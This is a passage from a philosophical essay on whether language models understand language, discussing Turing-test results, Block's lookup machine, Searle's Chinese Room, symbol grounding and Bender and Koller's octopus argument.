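But the scores are a poor measure of understanding. GPT-4.5's score fell by half when Jones and Bergen removed the persona, which is very unlikely to have halved its understanding of English. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it could translate, summarize and answer questions that ELIZA could not handle. Most judges made small talk, asking about people's days, opinions and feelings. They tended to take small typos, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner as signs of a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem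 More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness."

He also says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do it. This is a fair criticism of their social insight, but it has little to do with whether they understood the judges' questions.

A failed Turing test is very weak evidence that a system does not understand language. An odd-sounding voice can reveal that a system is a machine even if it understood every word, which is why Turing excluded voices from his test. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, listeners judged the best system human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for human speakers.

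A pass is better evidence than a failure, but weaker than Turing might have hoped. His examiner pressed the machine on what a line of poetry meant, while most of these judges asked less demanding questions. Someone who holds an ability-based account can accept all of this, because the account requires a system to use language well in new cases, not to pass for a student.

### Block's stored conversations

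The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that human judges are a bad standard for intelligence. They might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed machine-like, and accept a stupid one, as ELIZA's users did. He therefore improved the behavioural view before arguing against it. On his version, a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

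He then described a machine that would have this capacity. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is huge but finite. A very large team would go through them all and keep every one in which the second party's remarks make sense. To make the replies convincing, the team might model them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would store the resulting list.

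When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth. It can go on like this for an hour, whatever the user types. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes came from one of the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, and whose games look brilliant only because he copies each grandmaster's moves against the other.

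Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. If he is right, the same is probably true of understanding.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them, which allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that understanding simply is a capacity for sensible conversation is false if a system could conceivably have that capacity without understanding.

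This answers the objection as far as definitions go, but the objection still affects what we can infer from behaviour. No real system could store all those conversations, so a real system that talks sensibly about anything must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Its behaviour is therefore some evidence about how it works inside. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon said that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities. A defender of the behavioural view could therefore define intelligence as sensible conversation produced without such an explosion. Block correctly points out that this concedes his point, because the new definition includes a condition on how the system works inside.

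The demand for new cases worked against LOOK-UP, but it fails against Block's machine for the first hour, because nothing a user types in that time is new to it. If a user invents a word, defines it and asks for a sentence that uses it, the team has already written a reply, since people could type that exchange in an hour. The machine could not discuss this morning's news, but Block thinks a castaway like Robinson Crusoe, who could not discuss it either, can be perfectly intelligent. Nor could the machine go on past an hour unless the team made a longer list. Block answers that people have a limit too, because they die. One could reply that a person's way of producing sentences has no built-in limit, even if a lifetime does. That may well be true, but it is again a claim about what goes on inside the person.

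Some philosophers have resisted even this. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. For this argument to work, there must be something the machine would say, or fail to say, that reveals its lack of intelligence. That is difficult to find, at least within the hour of conversation, because Block stipulates that every reply is sensible.

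Language models differ from Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B's 405 billion parameters are far too few to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, and nobody wrote its replies in advance. Block says that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built it. But he also suggests that a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people do in a Turing test. A good conversation with a given model won't settle whether it works by something like that mixture.

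### The Chinese Room

Block thought that the wrong kind of processing could rule out intelligence. Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) went much further, arguing that no program is enough for understanding, however well it works. Searle was responding to claims about Roger Schank's story programs, but he said the argument applied to any program.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and the symbols he returns answers. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. In outline,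 the argument is:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs that program understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. The man in the room does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't depend on which program the man follows, so Searle thinks a better program would not produce understanding. The argument counts equally against the view that the right behaviour is enough, because the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's even though he doesn't understand Chinese.

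Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts humans as machines that think. He allows that an artificial machine might think too, if it had the same power to produce mental states as a brain has. But he denies that anything could understand *solely* because it runs a program. He argues that a program works on symbols by their shapes alone, or in his terms has a syntax but no semantics. For example, a calculator can print "4" without understanding that "4" means four.

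Searle also anticipates the objection that "understanding" is vague and comes in degrees. He agrees, and says that he understands English fully, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But his argument needs only the clear cases, and he says the computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his understanding of German.

### Three replies

According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules, paper and stored symbols does. This is an objection to the first premise. The man is doing the job of a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor alone to understand anything.

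Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Since the system is just a part of him, Searle says, it can't understand either. But this doesn't follow. A games console simulated on a laptop can run out of memory while the laptop has plenty. Similarly, the Chinese-answering system in the man's head might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

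Searle argues that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. But the two sides disagree about exactly this. If someone asked the system in Chinese what a hamburger is, it would give a good answer. Searle replies that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and whether passing is enough was the original question. He is right, so the systems reply doesn't show that the room understands Chinese. But Searle hasn't shown that it doesn't, and he is left relying on the feeling that a man with a rulebook obviously doesn't add up to anything that understands.

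The intuition that nothing in Searle's room understands deserves some suspicion, because readers who find it obvious are probably imagining a man with a thick book, and that picture is far too simple. A model like LLaMa-3.1-405B does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it produces, or about 810 billion, so a man doing one operation a second would need more than 25,000 years to produce a single token. Searle can fairly say that speed makes no difference in principle, but it isn't clear that an intuition about a man with a book is any guide to a process billions of times larger.

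The robot reply, from Yale, proposes putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle first notes that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough by itself. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he knows none of this and still understands nothing. This argument has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since the man's ignorance does not show that the robot is ignorant. The robot reply does, however, shift the discussion from programs to symbol grounding, the question of how words connect to what they stand for.

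The brain-simulator reply is the hardest for Searle to answer. Suppose a program copies every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If we deny that the program understands, it seems we should also deny that she does. In response, Searle imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each of her synapses, until the right Chinese answers come out. He thinks it absurd to suppose that the pipes understand Chinese, either alone or together with the man. He says the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

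The idea that Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese sounds absurd, but so would the idea that a few pounds of wet tissue does, if we weren't used to it. Searle has a better argument, which is that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulation of the chemistry of lactation produces no milk. He thinks understanding is a biological product in the same way. But simulating some things does produce them. If one computer simulates another computer doing a sum, it gets the sum. Much therefore depends on whether understanding is more like milk or more like arithmetic. Searle would say that even the computer's arithmetic is meaningless to the computer. He may be right, but anyone who doubts his view of understanding will doubt this too, and the thought experiment gives them no new reason to change their minds.

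Searle allows that behaviour is good evidence. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, he says, it would be rational to believe it had a mind until we learned that it was only following a program. When critics ask how he knows that other people understand anything, he replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. This is a good answer to Turing's point about the polite convention, because we can rely on behaviour every day without supposing that understanding consists only of behaviour.

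### Being about something and feeling like something

Searle says that the room lacks intentionality. A mental state has intentionality if it is about something, as a belief may be about the weather or a desire about lunch. The word has no special connection to intending. He gives undirected anxiety as an example of a state without intentionality. Such anxiety feels like something, so a state can involve experience without being about anything. The reverse seems possible too, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France.

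The demand for intentionality is different from the experience requirement, which concerns consciousness. Searle's 1980 argument, as stated, is about intentionality alone. He later tied intentionality to consciousness, but one need not accept that link. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, someone who rejects it could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

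The best case for saying that understanding requires experience comes from words for experiences. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what "love" is. The girl may use the word without mistakes, and could probably write a decent essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, but her mother means that she has not yet had the experience the word refers to.

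Someone may know that bereaved people sleep badly, avoid certain rooms and resent cheerful advice, and may comfort a grieving friend tactfully. After losing a parent, the same person may say that they had never really understood grief. If we take this at face value, they learned something from the loss that they had lacked even when they said all the right things. A system that has never felt anything would lack it too, however well it comforted people. The argument is strongest for understanding another person's feelings, which arguably involves imagining what it is like to have them.

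One answer from those who think understanding can exist without consciousness is that the *feeling* of understanding is unreliable. People often feel that they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it, and a student may feel lost and still get everything right. This doesn't fully answer the argument about grief, which depends on having felt grief, not on feeling that one understands it.

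A better answer, which Chen and colleagues also raise, is that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps a person can form an accurate inner model of love only by falling in love. The understanding would then be the model itself, and a machine that acquired the same model in another way would understand love without having felt it. It is unclear whether a machine could acquire the model in another way, and there is no accepted way of measuring experience that would help settle the question.

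Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to some words. Nobody needs a particular feeling to understand "visa" or "seventeen", so the case of love gives no reason to deny that an unfeeling machine understands a question about immigration rules. People may apply the requirement more widely than the argument justifies because of how they imagine the Chinese Room. Searle asks readers to picture being the man inside, which would feel quite unlike speaking Chinese. Chen and colleagues suggest that this difference may help explain why we credit the speaker with understanding and not the man. If so, people are convinced that the room understands nothing partly because a familiar feeling is absent, even though such a feeling is not part of Searle's official argument.

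## Understanding as connecting words to the world and to what speakers intend

Even if understanding the word "visa" takes no particular feeling, we would hesitate to say that someone understood it if they didn't know that it stands for a kind of travel permit, or that people who ask about visas usually want to enter a country. Many critics think language models are in this position with every word. On their view, understanding means connecting words to things outside language, including what the speaker intends to communicate, and a system that has only received text cannot make that connection.

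### A dictionary with no way out

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, no matter how many the learner looks up.

Harnad thinks this would be difficult but not hopeless for an adult who already speaks another language, since people have deciphered ancient languages in roughly this way. They could do so because they had a first language and knew a lot about the world. He thinks the task is impossible for someone trying to learn Chinese as a *first* language, and he says a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. We can interpret its symbols as we interpret the words in a book, by supplying the meaning ourselves.

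Harnad argues that connecting a program to the world with a camera leaves the hard part unsolved, because picking out the horses from everything else the camera records is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. In his proposal, a learner keeps copies of the shapes that objects cast on the eye, which are enough to judge whether two animals look alike. From many such shapes it learns the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and the word "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. The learner can then pick up many other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the words "a horse with stripes", without seeing a zebra.

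Harnad was writing about programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as Schank's did. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems and thought they might be good at learning the features. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues on similar grounds that the problem does not arise inside a language model, because the model has no internal symbols that need grounding. That seems right about the model's internals, but its input and output words are still symbols in the ordinary sense, and a model that has received only text is learning from something like a vastly larger version of Harnad's dictionary.

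### Bender and Koller's definitions

The best-known argument that language models cannot get out of the dictionary is the one that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made in 2020. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Here *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of communicative intents. *E* × *I* contains every possible pairing of the two, and *M* contains only the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. Conventional meaning is a second relation,

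*C* ⊆ *E* × *S*,

which pairs each expression with its conventional meanings, the members of *S*.

If *e* is "Open the window!", *C* pairs it with a conventional meaning *s*, roughly that the speaker is telling the hearer to open a certain window, and *s* is the same whoever says it. *M* pairs the same words with many different intents *i*. A teacher in a stuffy classroom may want the nearest pupil to let in some air, while someone who is locked out may want a flatmate to let them climb in. The hearer first works out *s* from the words, then uses the situation and some guesses about the speaker's mind to work out *i*. A flatmate who opens the window only an inch, too little to climb through, has worked out *s* but not *i*.

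One expression can convey many intents, so nobody could recover the intent *i* from the expression *e* alone. The definition in Bender's (2024) slides, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, therefore has the listener recover the intent "in a context". Sometimes the listener has to get most of the intent from the context, as in an example Bender and Koller borrow, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", meaning that they should put a hand inside their coat.

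Both relations connect language to something outside it. The teacher's intent concerns an actual window, and a conventional meaning has to be something one can interpret, for instance by checking whether a sentence is true in some model of the world. Things outside language include bank accounts, computer file systems and situations the speaker has imagined, so the definition does not require anyone to see or touch what they talk about.

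Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn either relation, because its training data contains expressions but not intents or conventional meanings.

### The octopus test

They illustrate the thesis with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot observe the islands and knows no English at first. But it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A says. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A's messages, pretending to be B.

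At first this works. A and B have mostly exchanged trivial notes about their days to make the evenings less dull. Such messages are mainly social, so a reply only has to be coherent and sound like B.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks how B's turned out. O has no idea what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it has noticed that these words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that this is because A alone supplies the reply's meaning. People who produce English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumes that the sender does too.

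Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs B to suggest a way of making a weapon. This is a new problem about particular objects, and there is no stock reply that will do. Here, Bender and Koller say, O would fail the Turing test, if the bear didn't eat A before A noticed anything wrong. They gave a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear and run to the store. (Its successor GPT-3 could already produce passable advice with some coaxing.)

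Bender and Koller's octopus resembles Searle's man in the room, but the two arguments make opposite assumptions about behaviour. Searle grants that the man's answers are perfect but denies that they show understanding. Bender and Koller say that a system trained only on form would eventually give bad answers, because it cannot connect what it says to the world. So one can accept either argument and reject the other.

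Gubelmann cites Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson, who point out that only a few specialists could give good advice on fighting a bear, and nobody concludes that the rest of us don't understand English. This is a sound objection to using the bear as a test of understanding. But in *To Dissect an Octopus*, the NLP researcher Julian Michael (2020) says the story was meant to draw attention to what B has and O lacks, not to be a test whose results would establish the thesis. B may have nothing useful to say either, but B knows that A is holding some pieces of wood and is in danger from a large animal.

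### Java and the photographs

The octopus has to both learn what English means and think up a useful reply. Bender and Koller therefore add two simpler cases that require only learning the meaning.

One thought experiment uses Java, a programming language, because the meaning of a program depends far less on context than the meaning of a sentence in ordinary language. It treats a program's meaning as a function from inputs to outputs. The meaning of a program that squares numbers, for example, is the function that turns 3 into 9 and 4 into 16. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no examples of what any program does when it runs. The person then gives the model a program and asks for its output.

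In the other case, the model receives a great deal of English text and a large collection of photographs, with no captions or anything else connecting the two. It must then state how many dogs are jumping in a new photograph.

Both tests look ridiculous, and Bender and Koller agree that they are unfair. They argue that the tests are unfair because they require something that was never in the training data, whatever the model's design and however long it trains. The photograph test is more persuasive because the model has plenty of information about dogs in both text and photographs and lacks only the link between them. The Java test is weaker than it looks because real Java code often includes examples of what the code does.

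### Which systems the conclusion covers

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained *only* to predict strings of text. Their conclusion applies to such systems whatever their design, and they say explicitly that more text would not help. It does not cover systems that learn from text paired with images, or from conversations in which someone has recorded whether the speakers succeeded.

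It also does not cover a system trained on text that people have labeled for meaning. In some datasets, for instance, pairs of sentences are labeled by whether the second follows from the first. Bender and Koller accept that a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from such labels, and that something a language model picks up from plain text might help with this later learning "without being meaning itself".

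They are undecided about one kind of case. People on the internet often write "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary, and a user can get a language model to summarize an article by putting "tl;dr" after it. One could say that the model has learned to produce summaries without understanding the article, or that the user, by declaring what the cue stands for, has provided information that goes beyond form.

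These limits exclude current chat models, which are first trained to predict text and then trained in other ways, including on people's ratings. A rating of whether a reply gave the user what they wanted is at least some evidence of what the user intended. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whom Gubelmann discusses, argue that such feedback can connect a model's words to the world. A critic could reply that the ratings are too crude to teach much, but that would be a claim about how much these models have learned, not a proof that they could not have learned anything.

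In her 2024 slides, which discuss ChatGPT, Bender calls it "obvious" that large language models do not understand. She derives this from the ideas that language pairs forms with meanings and that using it is a joint activity between people who are aware of each other. Her conclusion may be true, but it goes well beyond what the 2020 argument establishes.

### How children learn words

Research on children suggests that hearing a language is not enough to learn it. Bender and Koller cite this research in reply to the argument that language models could learn meaning from text because children learn a language just by hearing it. One study mentions Dutch children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German. In an experiment, infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell apart certain Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin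 television or radio.

Word learning seems to depend on joint attention, in which the child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Toddlers whose carers more often named what the child was already looking at had larger vocabularies. Babies who were better at following another person's gaze while babbling at 10 or 11 months understood more words seven or eight months later.

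This is good evidence against the comparison with children. It is much weaker evidence for Bender and Koller's other conclusion, that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. Television shows the things that people are talking about, so it provides more than form. If children learn little from it, they need another person, not just a link between words and objects. The Mandarin experiment is about sounds, which are part of a language's form. If the infants' failure carried over to machines, language models should be unable to learn form from passive exposure, but Bender and Koller agree that they learn a good deal of it.

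### Whether the definition decides the result

A common objection to Bender and Koller is that their definition of meaning guarantees their conclusion. They define meaning as a link to something outside language, then conclude that a system without access to anything outside language can't learn it. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this kind of position "axiomatic rejection".

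Bender and Koller reply that they made their working definition as general as they could. They left open what conventional meanings consist of and insisted only that meaning connects form with something other than language. They say a theory without this connection would ignore a core function of language, conveying what people intend.

That is a reasonable defence of the definition, and the charge is in any case not quite right. Their argument can be set out like this:

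1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and things outside language.
2. The training data of a pure language model contains only expressions.
3. No system can learn a relation from data that contains only one side of it.
4. Therefore, a pure language model cannot learn meaning.

Only the first step is a definition. The second is true of the systems they have in mind. The conclusion depends mostly on the third, a substantial claim that could be false even if we accept their definition of meaning.

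Michael points out that systems learn about things missing from their data all the time. Suppose a shop records how many umbrellas it sells each day but not the weather. A program that looks for hidden patterns might work out that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and how many umbrellas the shop sells on each. It would have learned quite a lot about the weather without any weather data, although it couldn't identify which kind of day is wet. Michael cautions that such a program starts with a very strong assumption about what kind of hidden pattern to look for. Still, the example shows that having data from only one side does not by itself prevent a system from learning about the other.

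### Whether meaning is use

A more radical objection rejects the first step and starts from Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. Text is a huge record of people using words, so perhaps a system learns what the words mean by learning the patterns in that record.

Bender and Koller reply that "use" in this slogan means what people do with words in the world to convey something to each other. A collection of text is a record of that activity, so the distribution of words in it is not "use" in this sense.

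Gubelmann accepts that use is something people do, but thinks this favours the models. On his account, "this is a dog" has a meaning because a community has norms about when it is correct to say it, while "Tkr br drkg" has none because there are no such norms for it. People who follow the norms leave patterns in what they write, from which a language model can infer the norms. If meaning consists in these norms, the model has learned meaning, and there is no further problem of connecting words to objects.

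Gubelmann also extends the octopus story. Suppose O can listen to another pair of islanders, C and D, who are world-class at fighting off bears with sticks and never talk about anything else. After enough listening, O could give A excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. He says O had needed more of the same kind of input, not a different kind.

This is a good objection to the bear case, but I doubt it would trouble Bender and Koller much. They anticipate the suggestion that O might hear enough to always have something suitable to say. They reply that people constantly form new intents about changing circumstances, so O would have to memorize infinitely many exchanges. That reply works only if O can do nothing but memorize. If O can combine what it has heard about bears with what it has heard about catapults, it may not need to have heard about both together.

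Gubelmann's appeal to norms has its own difficulty, because following some norms requires a connection to the world. One norm for "this is a dog" is that you should say it about dogs and not about foxes. A model may learn from text that this is the norm, but following it in the presence of an actual fox takes more than text. So on the pragmatic view, the connection to the world is still one part of using words correctly, though a system can have many of the other parts without it.

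### Traces of the world in text

Bender and Koller's colleagues noticed a problem with the Java example. The training data does contain inputs and outputs, because programmers often write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works, and store them on GitHub too. A test for the squaring program might read `assertEquals(square(4), 16)`, which checks that the program returns 16 when given 4.

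Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests. But they say a developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, which would give it partial grounding in addition to form.

Michael's answer to this is strong. The system doesn't need to be told that unit tests are special. If the text so far is `assertEquals(square(4),` then the most probable continuation is the number that the program returns, so a system trained to predict the next token gets a lower error if it works that number out. Simulating the code is thus one of the problems involved in predicting the text. Other code contains fainter clues. For example, programmers nearly always use whole numbers within a certain range to pick an item from a list, which restricts what the arithmetic leading up to those numbers can be.

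A system that learns Java from programmers' tests might learn the programmers' habits instead of what Java does, because programmers don't choose tests at random and may favor certain kinds of input. The system cannot run an experiment to find out which it has learned. Michael thinks this inability to intervene may be important for learning cause and effect, though he doesn't claim to know how important.

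In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy makes a more general version of the objection. Astronomers, he says, were once in O's position, seeing lights move in patterns but unable to visit or influence them. They considered many wrong theories before finding better ones, and a preference for simple theories helped. O might likewise consider possible worlds above the sea and settle on the simplest one that would explain the messages. The comparison makes O's position look a little better than it is, because astronomers could see the planets and knew what it was for an object to move. But Guerzhoy is surely right that something can be unobserved and still be possible to infer.

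He also points to a failed prediction. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", got answers such as "seven" and "ten", and suggested that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". Researchers have since trained small networks to add. Bender and Koller themselves describe arithmetic as an external world that language has to be interpreted into. If they are right, a system that learns to add from strings of digits has learned something about a world outside language.

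Bender's later version of the thought experiment tries to rule out such routes. Bender presented it in 2023 as an update to the octopus, and the blog post *Trip to the library* (2025) reprints much of it. Bender asks whether someone who knows no Thai could learn to understand written Thai, given unlimited time in the National Library of Thailand, with meals provided. There is nobody to talk to, and Bender has removed every book with pictures or with any writing that isn't Thai.

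Bender goes through suggestions people have made to her. You might recognize a book from its layout as a translation of something you know well, but then you are using knowledge from outside the library. You might count which strings are most common and guess that they function like "and" or "the", but that uses your knowledge of other languages and tells you little about what the books say. You might see which words are unusually common in each section of the library. Bender agrees that this would sort the vocabulary in an interesting way, but asks how you would find out what any of the words mean.

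The thought experiment vividly shows how little you can get from a page of unfamiliar writing, but it is a weaker guide to what a machine could do. A reader of the blog remarks that a person in the library could not explain satisfactorily what a sentence means, whereas a language model has a good chance of doing so. The reader agrees with Bender that the model doesn't understand, but the difference still suggests that our own helplessness in the library is weak evidence of how much can be learned from the books.

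Bender's main reply, that successful strategies bring in outside knowledge, also has a problem. Every learning system must start with a tendency to prefer some patterns to others, or it could not generalize. Michael suggests that O's tendency might be "in the octopus's DNA". If a tendency to look for simple explanations, or to expect that texts report events in order, counts as outside knowledge, then no real system learns from form alone, and the thesis would be true but apply to nothing.

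### The octopus comes ashore

Michael uses colour words to show how a system might learn something about meaning without learning all of it. Suppose that O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out. It doesn't know what "light", "warm" or "vivid" are like. It then follows the cable to the shore, finds A and asks for a demonstration of those few words. Now it can pick out something lavender, although nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. This raises the question of when O learned what "lavender" means.

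Michael says the only answer he can accept is that O learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land. If O had met A first and heard about lavender afterwards, it would have ended up with the same knowledge, and nobody would deny that the messages had taught it something about the word's meaning. It seems arbitrary to deny this just because the messages came first. The case is like Harnad's zebra example, except that the definition comes before the learner has encountered horses and stripes.

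When people raised the point during the 2020 conference, Bender replied that a learner with a "toe hold" could in principle combine it with the structure of language to "get a long ways", though she did not say that such a system existed. Graham Neubig, another NLP researcher, proposed a milder version of the thesis, that training on form makes meaning easier to learn but at least a little grounding is necessary. A researcher could measure how much each stage contributes by comparing how much information the system learned from text with how much it then needs to match words to things.

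Bender and Koller say that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that syntax captures something about meaning. They call this a "reflection" of meaning. That description is fair if the octopus has learned only that "coconut" and "mango" appear in similar sentences, but it seems to understate what the octopus has learned if it can name every colour after three or four demonstrations.

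So the disagreement is largely about how many words a system must learn by meeting the things they stand for before it can learn the rest from text. If it must learn most words this way, one at a time, then Bender and Koller are right about everything that matters. If a few demonstrations are enough, the octopus still could not fully understand "lavender" while underwater, but this gives us little reason to think that it was learning the wrong thing. We can't determine from the thought experiments which is the case.

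### What could count against the thesis

It is also unclear what a system would have to do to prove Bender and Koller wrong. They claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and Koller added at the conference that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose it. Michael observes that they are claiming only that *some* such test exists, so a system could pass any number of tests and still fail a later one.

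Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from text in each of two languages, without any examples of translations. They say that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That could well be true, but someone who responds to every success this way will never find out if they are mistaken.

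Failures are not very informative either. Michael points out that GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages plausibly, not to be right or helpful. It once continued "Three plus five equals" with a conversation between Elsa and Olaf, characters in the film *Frozen*. This doesn't answer the sum, but it is a reasonable guess at what might come next on a web page. A system might be able to answer a question but fail because the prompt doesn't bring out that ability. O's task, by contrast, was to imitate B, which is what it had practised, so its failure would tell us more than GPT-2's did.

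### The right hill

Bender and Koller also question, more broadly, how the field judges its progress. They compare research to climbing, since a climber can keep gaining height on the wrong hill. Viewed from the bottom up, NLP in 2020 was doing very well, with new records on many tasks every year. From the top down, progress depends on whether this work leads toward the final goal of a system that understands language as people do. They point out that researchers who wrote grammars by hand, and later those who used statistics, also felt they were making steady progress, until each approach ran into problems it could not solve.

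Nobody can be sure which line of research is right until afterwards, but Bender and Koller make some suggestions. Researchers should test a system on many tasks, since conventional meaning does not change from one task to another. They should put more effort into creating careful tests, and be suspicious if a system agrees with the answer key more often than people agree with each other. They should also investigate successes as thoroughly as errors, because systems have sometimes scored well by exploiting accidental patterns in the test data.

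This advice is sensible whether or not meaning can be learned from form. Michael, who thinks the octopus test proves rather little, agrees with it for a reason that doesn't depend on that question. Suppose that a language model answers factual questions well. We could say that it has stored facts, or equally that it has stored what encyclopedias report, what most people believe, what American schools teach or what has been in the news. These overlap a great deal, so a good score on ordinary questions doesn't distinguish them. They differ when the encyclopedia is wrong or a common belief is false, and nothing in the task of predicting text favors the truth in those cases. Someone who wants true answers has to specify that separately, even if the model gets better at predicting text.

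## Understanding as having the right internal model

Examining a language model's internal states might show whether it has stored the facts or only what encyclopedias report, when its answers can't. On a model-based account, those states also determine whether the model understands, because understanding is having internal states with the right organization. Anyone who holds this view has to say what that organization is and then find out whether a given system has it.

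### Meaning as a role among concepts

Conceptual role semantics is the theory that the content of a concept lies in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, illustrate it with the postage stamp. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them larger than a house for very big parcels, and some stamps today are just barcodes. Nobody has thought of every possible stamp in advance, so the concept can't be a mental list of them. It depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and it changes when they do. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with one.

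On this theory, a language model has part of a concept if its internal states have some of the relations that make up the concept's role. Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has acquired important pieces of the role of "stamp" once it assigns a high probability to people affixing stamps to letters to get them delivered. It may lack other pieces, such as what stamps look like. They treat reference as one optional part of a role, which matters only for some concepts. People's concepts also grow piecemeal. "Water" meant something before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery added to its role.

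If this is right, a model's design and training data aren't enough to show what meanings it has, and researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This weakens the argument that a model can't have meanings because it was trained only on text, but it also weakens hasty arguments that a model does have them. A model may give the sentence about stamps a high probability just because the sentence is common. To have the role, it should also infer the right consequences when something changes, for instance if a country made all post free. Piantadosi and Hill relied mostly on models' success at tasks that seem to need such relations, and on similarities between the models' word representations and human judgements. This evidence is suggestive, but their theory calls for a closer examination of the models' internal states.

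### Concepts as causal models

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) argue that understanding requires more than a web of associations. They describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are internal models of categories, situations, events and oneself. Software can recognize faces without such models. It doesn't represent the fact that faces are parts of bodies, or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation.

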